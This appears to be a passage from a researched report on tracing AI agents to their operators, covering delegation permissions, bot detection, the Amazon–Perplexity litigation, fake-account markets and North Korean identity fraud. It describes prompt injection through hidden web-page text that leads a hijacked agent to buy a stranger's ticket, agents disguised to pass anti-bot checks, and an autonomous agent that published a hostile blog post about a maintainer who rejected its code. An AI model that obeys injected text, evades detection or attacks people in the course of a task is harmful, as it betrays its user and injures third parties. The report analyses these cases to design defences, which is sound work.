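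The privacy protection is weaker than that of a personhood credential, which is meant to stay anonymous even if the issuer and the sites pool their records. Here, nothing mathematical prevents the two agencies from combining their records. He and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that compelling two agencies at least leaves a procedural record. That record protects users only if someone independent can examine it and object. Whether Chinese law provides such protection is outside the paper's scope.

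Its authors also have a stake in the system. They work for the State Information Center, which issues the agents' addresses, and for other organisations, including a technology company. They wrote before the public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements of how well the system works.

They don't recommend it for every country, because in their framework the choice depends partly on whether private companies or the state poses the greater threat to users. The Chinese design might benefit a small business that doesn't want platforms to learn its identity, but it would not benefit a journalist who fears the government.

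### A hijacked agent with valid permission

Finding Anna doesn't help much if she did nothing wrong. Suppose a web page about cheap fares contains hidden instructions for agents to book tickets in a stranger's name. Railfinder's agent reads the page, follows the instructions, and uses genuine tokens to order one ticket from Cologne to Berlin for €74 on Wednesday at noon. Anna's permission didn't name the passenger, so the railway sells the ticket, and the stranger gets a free trip.

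The limits still reduced the damage. The hijacked agent couldn't have bought ten tickets from the railway or spent €500 there. South and colleagues argue for enforcing limits outside the AI model because hidden text can mislead the agent but doesn't change ordinary software, such as the code that compares €500 with the €75 limit.

This works only if the permission is narrow and the site enforces it. If Anna had let the agent read all her email and send messages to anyone, an attacker could have obtained her private correspondence without exceeding the agent's permissions. A site could also accept the tokens but fail to check the order against them.

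An attacker might even interfere while the permission is being written. If hidden text reaches the model that turns Anna's words into rules, the model could write "€800" instead of "€80". South and colleagues suggest keeping that step separate from the agent's ordinary work, which makes the attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anna's signature would be genuine even if the rules were wrong, so her best protection would be to read them before signing.

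### Sub-agents and missing principals

Delegation becomes harder to control when agents create other agents. Suppose Helper's agent creates ten sub-agents to look for tickets on ten sites and gives each a token for €80. Each token is within Anna's limit, but together the sub-agents could spend €800. Dividing the budget would leave each with €8, which wouldn't buy a ticket. A payment card with a single €80 limit would solve the problem, because all ten would draw on the same balance.

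A shared balance doesn't help with actions that cost nothing, such as sending messages. For those, Anna's token could forbid further delegation, or it could limit the number of sub-agents, which someone would have to count.

The Chinese system makes sub-agents easier to create, because those that use the same tool server as their parent inherit its link to the owner without registering. He et al. describe the separate registration of each agent as a deliberate check on how easily people can make them. An investigator could still find a sub-agent's owner, but might struggle to work out which sub-agent acted and on whose instructions.

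Sometimes there is no useful principal to find. Someone might instruct an agent to earn enough money to pay for its own server, then forget about it or die. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents aren't legal entities, so a victim can't sue the agent instead. The registered owner can also be a real person who is only a front for whoever is in control, a problem that He and colleagues acknowledge.

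Expiry dates are a good defence against abandoned agents. If Anna had to renew her permission every month, an agent she had forgotten would lose access within a month to any site that checked the date. A site could also require a third party to vouch for the agent. Chan and colleagues mention insurers as one possibility, and an insurer would have a financial reason to ask who was supervising it.

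Neither defence stops a principal who is present and dishonest. The man behind the Ohio account could sign a token allowing his agent to post on X, and the false caption would be within its limits. The token would show that he had authorised the post, but that evidence is useful only if someone can reach him and a court will hear the case.

### Limits on the action itself

A bad order can come with a valid permission, so the railway could add its own limits, as Loosemore recommends. It could send Anna the passenger's name and the price, and hold the ticket for half an hour before charging her. She would see the stranger's name and cancel.

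Chan and colleagues call for two kinds of infrastructure that would make this easier. An oversight layer watches for actions that need attention and lets a person or a trusted program step in, and a rollback mechanism undoes actions. They also suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, so that if malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, a website could close the agents' channel and keep serving people.

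Each safeguard reduces the convenience that led Anna to use an agent. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many approval requests start granting them without reading. If Anna gets 20 requests a day, she may approve the stranger's ticket too. It makes more sense to ask her only about actions that are unusual, expensive or impossible for a site to reverse.

The request also has to reach Anna by a route the agent doesn't control. If the railway emails her a confirmation link and the agent manages her inbox, a hijacked agent can click the link itself. A message to her banking app would be safer, as long as she hasn't given the agent access to that too.

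## Agents that do not declare themselves

Signatures, agent IDs and delegation tokens identify only the agents whose operators choose to use them. An operator that leaves them out loses nothing unless sites treat its agent worse as a result, and sites often can't tell that a visitor is an agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven agents published a stable User-Agent name and a list of IP addresses that sites could check. Six used User-Agent names like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

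These figures come from public documents, not from tests of how the agents behaved, so an agent that discloses its nature would still count among the 21 if no document mentions it. According to the AI Agent Index website, 23% of the companies responded when the researchers asked for corrections. Many of the 30 are tools that businesses use to build their own agents, and the makers of those tools generally leave disclosure to the business.

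Google has since begun checking signatures, but big companies may still be launching agents that don't send any. In September 2026, Amazon complained that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

### Why operators keep quiet

The simplest reason for an agent not to declare itself is that an honest label makes it easy to block. A shop that doesn't want agents can refuse every visitor that says it is one.

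Some agents, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas, run inside the user's own browser. Their requests come from the user's home connection, carry the user's login and have an ordinary browser's user-agent string. The operator could still sign each request, but it would have to do so remotely or put a key on the user's computer, where somebody might copy it.

Other operators don't think they have to identify their agents to sites. Perplexity, an AI company, argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so don't need to obey robots.txt when they fetch a page for a user. Browser Use, which makes an open-source agent, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

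### Browser traits and movement

A site that can't rely on labels has to infer what is visiting. It can examine the browser's traits, such as screen size, time zone and plugins, or it can watch how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared the two methods. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum, and ran seven agents on it for 1,000 trials each. They also recruited 56 students to do the same tasks on their own computers. A script recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features, and the researchers trained a program on most of the visits and tested it on the rest.

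Behaviour was much more revealing than browser traits, which were of limited use because several agents shared the same browser. Some agents pasted whole blocks of text or repeatedly deleted and retyped it. Others clicked buttons without moving the mouse across the page, or scrolled in instant jumps. The researchers' program detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

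The gap is striking, but the program had an easier task than Cloudflare's. It was tested on the same seven agents and the same website it was trained on, and its human data came from students at one university. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other agents, tasks and computers might give different results, and that future agents may behave more like people.

A site also needs to know how often a detector wrongly flags people as agents. Suppose a detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If 5,000 of a site's 100,000 visitors are agents, the detector flags 4,950 agents and 950 people, so about one in six flagged visitors is human. If only 500 are agents, it flags 495 agents and 995 people, so two thirds of flagged visitors are human. The same detector could therefore be useful to a ticket seller that gets many bots but a nuisance to a small newspaper that gets few.

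The mistakes would probably also affect some people more than others. Someone who uses a password manager pastes text, and someone who can't use a mouse may reach every button without moving a pointer, so either could look like an agent.

Imitating people convincingly is hard. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested five levels of disguise. Even the most advanced, which replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements, failed to hide the agent because the way it clicked and scrolled still showed other signs of automation. However, the study excluded software that controls the computer without using the browser's automation tools, which the paper says would probably require different detection methods.

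Researchers who run online surveys have the same problem, because agents can fill in questionnaires. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording how long participants hold each key, how often they press backspace and where the cursor pauses. It says that basic bots move the cursor in unnaturally straight lines, but that newer models vary their movements. A detector trained on older agents may therefore miss newer ones.

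### Puzzles

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and AI agents on 20 kinds of modern CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, far more than any agent did.

That advantage has since gone, if Mozilla is right that bots now do better than people. People also failed about one puzzle in 15, so a site that allowed only one attempt would have turned away nearly 7% of its human visitors.

Some newer puzzles also check how the visitor reaches the answer. *HLL* (2026) includes a version in which the agent must both answer correctly and pass checks on the actions it took. Like other tests of behaviour, this can mistake people who behave unusually for programs. A user could also pass the test and then hand control back to the agent, as with Reddit's passkeys.

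### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow such agents in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, put Perplexity's decision not to declare the Assistant in the User-Agent header "at the core of the dispute". Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if the header had identified it. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the header after Amazon found a way to identify and block the Assistant.

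Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court granted an injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

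The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant is a tool rather than a person. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so on these facts it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said the conclusion was legally and technically correct.

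The ruling makes it harder to use hacking law against an undeclared agent, but it doesn't give the agent a right to shop without identifying itself. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. Amazon can also still regulate agents through the terms its customers agree to.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

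The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon evidently had a way to recognise Muse without a label. An agent that runs mostly on its operator's computers may be easier to recognise than one that runs in the customer's browser.

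Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should act openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That seems reasonable, but Amazon isn't neutral. It has its own AI agents and complains that outside agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Constantin reports that Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. If Meta had agreed to label Muse, the label would presumably have helped Amazon keep it out.

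### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An agent can be fairly open about being an AI without revealing who is responsible for it. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji. These are a running joke among users of OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents.

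Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with an 1,100-word blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that blogged complaints about the editors who had banned it.

Shambaugh investigated by collecting the account's public activity. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This pattern was good evidence that software was running the account, but it couldn't show who had started the software or what instructions it had.

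Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove the claim by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. Posting the key would show control of the agent without requiring a name.

The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator said they gave it very little guidance, typically in messages of five to ten words such as "respond how you want", and neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They left the agent running for six days after publication and did not explain why.

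They published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions such as "Don't stand down" and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks.

On The Shamblog, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These estimates are his own, and he was the target, but he also sets out the evidence against his view. For example, the operator could have invented the personality file, and the only independent record is of the agent's activity on GitHub.

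Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped.

### People posing as agents

A person could plausibly have been posing as MJ Rathbun. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained "a huge amount of clearly human activity" passed off as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. It's unclear how many of them wrote the posts themselves and how many told their agents what to write.

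No signal described so far can rule this out. A site can ask for evidence that a human is present, but proving that no human is involved is much harder. A signature from Helper, for instance, would show that a post came through Helper's systems, but a customer might have dictated every word.

If operators escaped blame whenever an agent acted alone, someone who wanted to defame a rival could write the attack and claim that an agent had written it on its own. It would be safer to hold operators responsible whether or not they ordered the act, perhaps with heavier penalties for those who did.

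### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty falls on the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, not on a customer who uses it for a task.

Article 50(1) protects people who interact with an AI, so it probably doesn't require the food bank's agent to declare itself if it only reads the wholesaler's stock page. The rule applies much more clearly to an agent that argues with strangers on a forum. Even there, MJ Rathbun's provider might have argued that the emoji made it obvious that MJ Rathbun was an AI.

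California's 2018 bot law applies to whoever uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability. The false voter's purpose fits the law well, but its audience is mostly in Ohio. The attack on Shambaugh wouldn't fit, because the agent wasn't selling anything or seeking votes. The law also doesn't require platforms to look for bots.

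Neither law requires an agent to name its operator. Someone trying to enforce either law against an unknown operator would have to start with the companies that dealt with the agent. The platform may have an email address and login records, the hosting company may have a payment card, and the model's provider may have both kinds of record. MJ Rathbun's operator made this harder by using several model providers, but a court could order each of them to hand over what it had.

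Investigators would find less if the operator ran an open model on a home computer, a case that worries Shambaugh. If the operator lives abroad, investigators may need help from a government that is unwilling to give it or is itself the principal.

Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. A platform could enforce such rules on accounts it already knows are agents by suspending any that no one takes responsibility for. It couldn't enforce them on hidden agents without requiring every account holder to be traceable, which would take anonymity away from people too.

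### Should sites treat unsigned automation as suspect?

If honest operators signed all their agents' requests, sites could treat any unsigned automation as suspicious and block it, but they would still have to distinguish it from people, whose requests are also unsigned. An agent in its user's browser may send exactly what the user would have sent.

A site could challenge every unsigned visitor, but much of the burden would then fall on people. Challenging only visitors who behave like software would be fairer, but the detector would again mistake some people for software, and it would also catch harmless automation such as the crawlers that archive the web. It is also unclear what counts as "automated". Perplexity told the court that the Assistant was most like a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, which few shops would want to block.

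The rule also depends on how sites treat agents that do sign. Suppose a shop refuses every signed agent and catches 30% of the unsigned ones. Operators then have no reason to sign, because unsigned agents still get in 70% of the time. Even if the shop caught 90% of them, an unsigned agent would have a better chance than a signed one. But if the shop admitted signed agents, perhaps with a spending cap, signing would be the better choice even if the shop caught only 30% of unsigned agents.

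Amazon is entitled to refuse agents, but it can't expect operators to declare their agents if declared agents are refused. A shop that wants agents to identify themselves honestly has to offer something in return, such as faster service or fewer CAPTCHAs. It can then be strict with unsigned visitors where mistakes are expensive, such as on large orders, and let everyone read the stock page.

A social network can't give the false voter in Ohio a reason to accept a label, because the account is useful only while people think it's human. Unlike a shop, the network can watch the account for months and may notice that nobody seems to type. But if the man behind the account pasted in each caption himself, a test for automation would find nothing.

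## What it costs to defeat each signal

A man can defeat the test for automation by pasting in his agent's captions by hand, which takes a few minutes a day. Whether he bothers depends on his budget, how long he can wait and what success is worth to him. A spammer has little money, wants it back within days and earns a fraction of a cent from each message. A government can spend money for years on something that never makes a profit.

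### A price per action

Suppose an identity costs *c* and lasts for *L* actions before the platform blocks it. Each action costs *c* divided by *L*, and the attacker profits if the average action earns more than that. If *L* is 50, a 10-cent identity costs 0.2 cents per action and a $20 one costs 40 cents. These prices are illustrative, though some phone codes sell for about 10 cents. This calculation leaves out labour and the risk of prison.

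Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, measured something close to both quantities for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. In late 2025, a ready-made fake account cost an average of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X, 11.6 on Bluesky and 71.5 on VKontakte, a Russian network. The researchers also bought fake engagement for their own posts. Five weeks later, platforms had removed, on average, 50.4% of the accounts that delivered it, ranging from 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. These rates are only a rough guide to *L*, because the sellers were probably using the accounts for other customers too.

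Researchers paid €252 for about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, or roughly four per euro cent. At that price, a seller could just about cover the cost of a 10-cent identity, but a $20 identity would have to last for several thousand actions to recover its cost.

### A thousand identities or one

Fake engagement needs identities in bulk, so its cost rises with the price of each one. A thousand false Ohio voters cost $100 at 10 cents per identity and $20,000 at $20. The operator also has to buy replacements whenever the platform removes them.

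The man behind the Ohio account needs only one account, so a $20 price won't stop him. It also won't stop a fraudster who expects to earn a salary under a false name. A price high enough to stop attacks like these would be more than most honest people could pay.

Some campaigns fall in between because their operators can't predict which posts will succeed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. An operator with a hundred cheap accounts can keep posting even if many of the posts fail.

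### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to study what happens when anyone can drop a bad reputation by changing names. In its model, members of a large online community meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what a name has done before, but new names are free.

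If names were permanent, members could punish a cheat in the next round, and almost everyone would cooperate. When new names are free, a cheat can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The community can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means they have to cooperate even though established members may sometimes cheat them. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again, which cancels out the gain from cheating.

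Honest newcomers are penalised too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If a share α of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 5% if a tenth of members leave each round and 11% if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. They give the example of eBay, where a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once.

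An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would burden poor members more than rich ones. In one version of the model, a rich member feels the fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one, so a fee high enough to deter the rich member keeps the poor one out. Friedman and Resnick found that the best fee would often exclude some people and still fail to deter the wealthiest. This is a serious objection to relying on a higher *c*, because a government is a very wealthy attacker.

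Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one free, permanent pseudonym per community, much like a personhood credential. They saw that someone could still collect several pseudonyms by using other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. Ford and Strauss, at MIT, similarly blamed bad behaviour on disposable identities rather than on anonymity.

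### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who get remote jobs at Western companies, often by posing as Americans. Its government takes an estimated 85–90% of what they earn. A false identity is hard to maintain with an employer, who may ask for documents, interview the applicant on camera and then work with the person every day.

In a typical scheme, the worker steals, buys or borrows a real American's name and documents. The new employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in alongside others in a "laptop farm". The worker then controls it from abroad. Because the laptop really is in an American home, it appears to the employer to be there.

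According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, one group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The jobs brought in over $5 million, and six helpers in the United States received nearly $700,000. That works out to roughly $9,000 in helpers' fees and $60,000 in revenue per identity. Two of the helpers received prison sentences, one of nine years and the other of seven years and eight months.

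Other cases show a similar pattern:

- **Arizona.** A $17 million scheme used 68 stolen identities to defraud 311 businesses, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. That is about $250,000 per identity, and between four and five businesses.
- **Upworksell.com.** Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran this website for overseas workers who wanted to buy or rent stolen identities. He managed as many as 871, as the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* reports, and his clients got jobs at 40 companies.
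- **Ohio and Texas.** In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over a scheme that allegedly earned about $3 million from more than 70 employers. It also announced that the FBI had searched or taken other action at more than 40 homes in Texas that month's announcement linked to known or suspected laptop farms.

North Korean IT workers get past stricter checks by paying Americans to appear on camera, verify identities, give fingerprints and take drug tests, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). They also pay to use social media and professional networking accounts with years of real activity. At least one serving American soldier has gone to prison for letting them use his identity, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026).

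A better camera or forgery detector won't catch a real person who gives real fingerprints. But these figures come only from schemes that investigators found, and they don't show how many applicants employers turned away. The checks may stop most attempts and still let through enough to make the business worthwhile.

### Accounts bought ready-made

Influence operations can also pay to get past checks. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from France and Spain that promoted Russian interests in France and seven African countries. Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. Some of the fake profiles appeared to come from account farms, which create accounts in bulk for others to use.

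The network had only eight Facebook accounts, 24 Facebook pages and six Instagram accounts, but about 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the pages. The operators used patriotic advertisements to attract an audience and then added political posts. They spent about $21,400 on advertising, so the profiles would have been a small part of the budget even at $100 each.

Meta removed more than 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. It believes their makers were probably letting them age so that they would look more trustworthy when used. Dormant accounts are hard to spot because they do almost nothing, but many of these could be identified by their names, which were unpronounceable strings of repeated Hindi consonants.

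Other operations steal accounts. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* reports that a Russian campaign took over hundreds of Bluesky accounts, many belonging to influential Americans. The security firm Alethea suspected that as many as 56 of the 77 accounts in a network on X had once belonged to real users.

### Five ways round a signal

An attacker can leave a signal out, pay for a genuine one, steal one, forge one, or hijack an account or agent that already has one. In the table, "low" means a few dollars or a little effort, "medium" means finding a willing helper, tricking a victim or having some technical skill, and "high" means defeating strong cryptography or a well-protected issuer. The ratings are rough and assume the attacker is trying to get a single identity past a check that works as intended.

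| Signal | Omission | Purchase or rental | Theft | Forgery | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential | Low | Low: buy a camera that signs | High: extract the camera's key | Medium: trick the camera | Medium: take over a phone that signs |
| Account location | High: X infers it | Medium: pay someone to host a laptop | Doesn't apply | Low: use a proxy | Medium: the country may later change |
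| Account age and history | Low: open a new account | Low: buy an aged account | Same as hijacking | Low: create an account and wait | Medium |
| Phone code | High if compulsory | Low: buy a code | Medium: trick the owner into sharing it | High: guess the code | Medium |
| Document and face check | Low if optional | Medium: pay a real person | Medium: the thief still needs a matching face | Medium, or high if the site reads the chip | Medium |
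| Employer or domain check | Low if optional | Low for a lookalike domain, medium for an employee's help | Medium: steal a work login | High | Medium |
| Personhood credential | Low if optional | Medium: rent one from its holder | Medium: steal an unlocked phone | High: corrupt an issuer | Medium: take over a linked agent |
| Signed agent request | Low | Low: become a customer of a known operator | High: steal the operator's key | High | Medium: hide instructions in a web page |
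| Delegation | Low if optional | Medium: pay someone to be the principal | High: the thief also needs the agent's key | High | Medium: hide instructions in a web page |
| Human-like behaviour | High: the site infers it | Medium: pay people to type | Doesn't apply | Medium: imitate a person | Medium: the new user may behave differently |

An attacker can easily get away with omitting a signal that honest people also lack, such as content credentials, which most platforms remove. Inferred signals, such as location or a pattern of behaviour, can't be left out.

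No signal is rated "high" in the purchase column. Cryptography can show that a credential is genuine, but that doesn't rule out renting, because a rented credential is genuine too. The best defence is to give owners something to lose if they rent out their credentials.

Strong checks, such as keys held in protected chips and signed passport data, help most against theft and forgery. Stolen personal details are much easier to use, as the North Korean cases show, because a paid helper can show their own face when a check requires one.

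Hijacking is rated "medium" for almost every signal because its difficulty depends on how well the owner protects the account or agent. A passport check at sign-up doesn't make a password harder to steal, and someone who steals the account also gets its followers.

### After the first check

The first check affects *c*, the price of an identity, while what the platform does afterwards affects *L*, the number of messages an identity can send before it is blocked. Suppose a site asks for an identity document, which raises the price of an identity to $20, but doesn't monitor the account afterwards. If the account sends 10,000 messages, each costs 0.2 cents, the same as with a 10-cent identity that the site blocks after 50 messages. Blocking abusive accounts quickly also spares honest users a stricter check, as long as the site doesn't block them by mistake.

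Platforms are often slow to act on fake accounts even when someone points them out. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts they had found, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. When Alethea described the network it had identified, 70 of the 77 accounts were still active.

Revocation is much less useful if the attacker can buy another identity the same day. A limit on re-enrolment forces him to find another willing person, which is harder than getting another phone number. In the Arizona scheme, the average identity worked at more than four businesses, presumably because each employer did its own checks and didn't know about the others.

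However, such a limit can block the wrong person. The FBI warns employers against relying on lists of banned names, partly because the names may belong to victims of identity theft. Tying the limit to a live face or a personhood credential reduces this risk, but anyone blocked by mistake needs a way to appeal because they can't open another account.

Combining signals helps a site both catch attackers and avoid blocking honest users. Suppose a site has three independent checks, each of which flags half of all attackers and 5% of honest users. If one flag is enough to block someone, the site stops 87.5% of attackers but also blocks 14% of honest users. If blocking requires two flags, the site stops only half of attackers but blocks just 0.7% of honest users. It could then ask anyone with a single flag for more evidence.

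The calculation is valid only if the checks are independent. A laptop farm provides an American connection, an American address and the employer's own laptop all at once, so one helper who keeps the laptop at home may be enough to defeat all three signals. Combining signals works better when an attacker would have to fake each one separately.

The FBI recommends a similar approach called "identity in depth", in which employers keep checking after they hire someone. It suggests looking for remote-control software, unusual hardware attached to the laptop and frequent changes of bank account or address. Any of these can be innocent, and the FBI warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees. North Korean teams are also adapting by spreading their laptops over more farms, so that they lose fewer jobs in a single raid.

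### What AI labour changes

Running a fake account used to take a person's time. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone earning $3 an hour writes 30 comments an hour, so each comment costs 10 cents in labour. With *L* at 50, increasing the price of an identity from 10 cents to $20 raises the total cost of a comment from 10.2 cents to 50 cents, about five times as much. If an AI model writes the comment for 0.1 cents, the same increase raises the total from 0.3 cents to 40.1 cents, more than 130 times as much. The price of an identity therefore matters more when labour is nearly free.

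AI also reduces *c* itself, but only the part spent on labour. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that could open accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. They still had to pay for phone codes, and on X and Instagram they usually also needed a CAPTCHA-solving service. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the software's accounts immediately. Software can't replace a helper who gives fingerprints in person, so the price of hiring one may fall less.

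The effect on *L* is less certain. An agent can give every account its own interests and style, which removes the repeated phrases that used to expose networks. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* finds that Russian and Chinese operations are changing partly to avoid platforms' bot detection. An agent can also do more before the platform reacts, although working too fast may give it away.

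Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, and Meta still found them through their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. But the report can't include networks that Meta missed, so it doesn't show how many evaded detection. Meta also says it hasn't yet seen attackers use autonomous agents at scale, and that defenders' advantage probably won't last indefinitely.

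North Korean workers already pass whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. AI agents could do some of that work for even less, so one rented identity might support several jobs at once. For very little money, an agent could also spend two years posting about Columbus restaurants and Ohio State football before it posts its first false caption.

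## What each signal reveals about its user

A real resident who posts about Columbus restaurants for two years tells strangers where she eats and which evenings she is out, while an agent can post for just as long without revealing a single true fact about the person running it. Signals like these reduce honest users' privacy, and it helps to be able to measure by how much.

Identifying information is usually measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of people someone could be. Halving 8 billion about 33 times leaves one, so it takes about 33 bits to single out one person. A fact that is true of *n* people gives log₂(8 billion ÷ *n*) bits. Learning that someone is in a country of 5 million people cuts the possibilities by a factor of 1,600, which is about 10.6 bits, while learning that they are in the United States gives only about 4.6 bits.

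### How harmless facts add up

Suppose a woman mentions her ZIP code, and 8,000 people live there. That gives 20 bits. Her date of birth gives nearly 15 more, if birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years, and her sex gives one. The total of about 36 bits is more than the 33 needed. This fits Sweeney's finding, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans. The paper also cites a study of mobile phone records in which four places and times were enough to identify 95% of people.

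The bits of identifying information in separate facts can be added together only when the facts are independent. People who already know that a user lives in Columbus learn very little more about her identity when they hear that she supports Ohio State football.

A fact also has to match something the observer can look up. A pseudonym made of 256 random bits doesn't identify anyone if no list connects it to a name. A phone number means little to most strangers, but the phone company may know exactly whose it is. What a signal reveals therefore depends on who receives it, and there are three cases to consider:

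- **The public.** A hostile government can read whatever appears on a profile, which is Human Rights Watch's objection to X's location panel. If an exile in a country of 5 million shows a region of 500 million instead, she gets back 6.6 of the 10.6 bits.
- **The relying site.** A health forum and a dating site that both hold her phone number can match their records, even if neither publishes it.
- **The issuer.** A company that checks passports may hold copies of them. A thief can steal those copies and a court can demand them.

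A passport check can look very private to readers, who see only a tick, while the checking company has everything.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. Most sites used credit-rating agencies, which checked details such as the person's name and resident registration number, a national ID number. Readers could still see only a nickname. The site had to keep the identity information until six months after a post was removed, so the site might keep it forever if nobody deleted the post. The rule covered 35 websites at first and 153 by 2009.

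Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* looked for 34 swear words on a political forum where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing at least one fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same months a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

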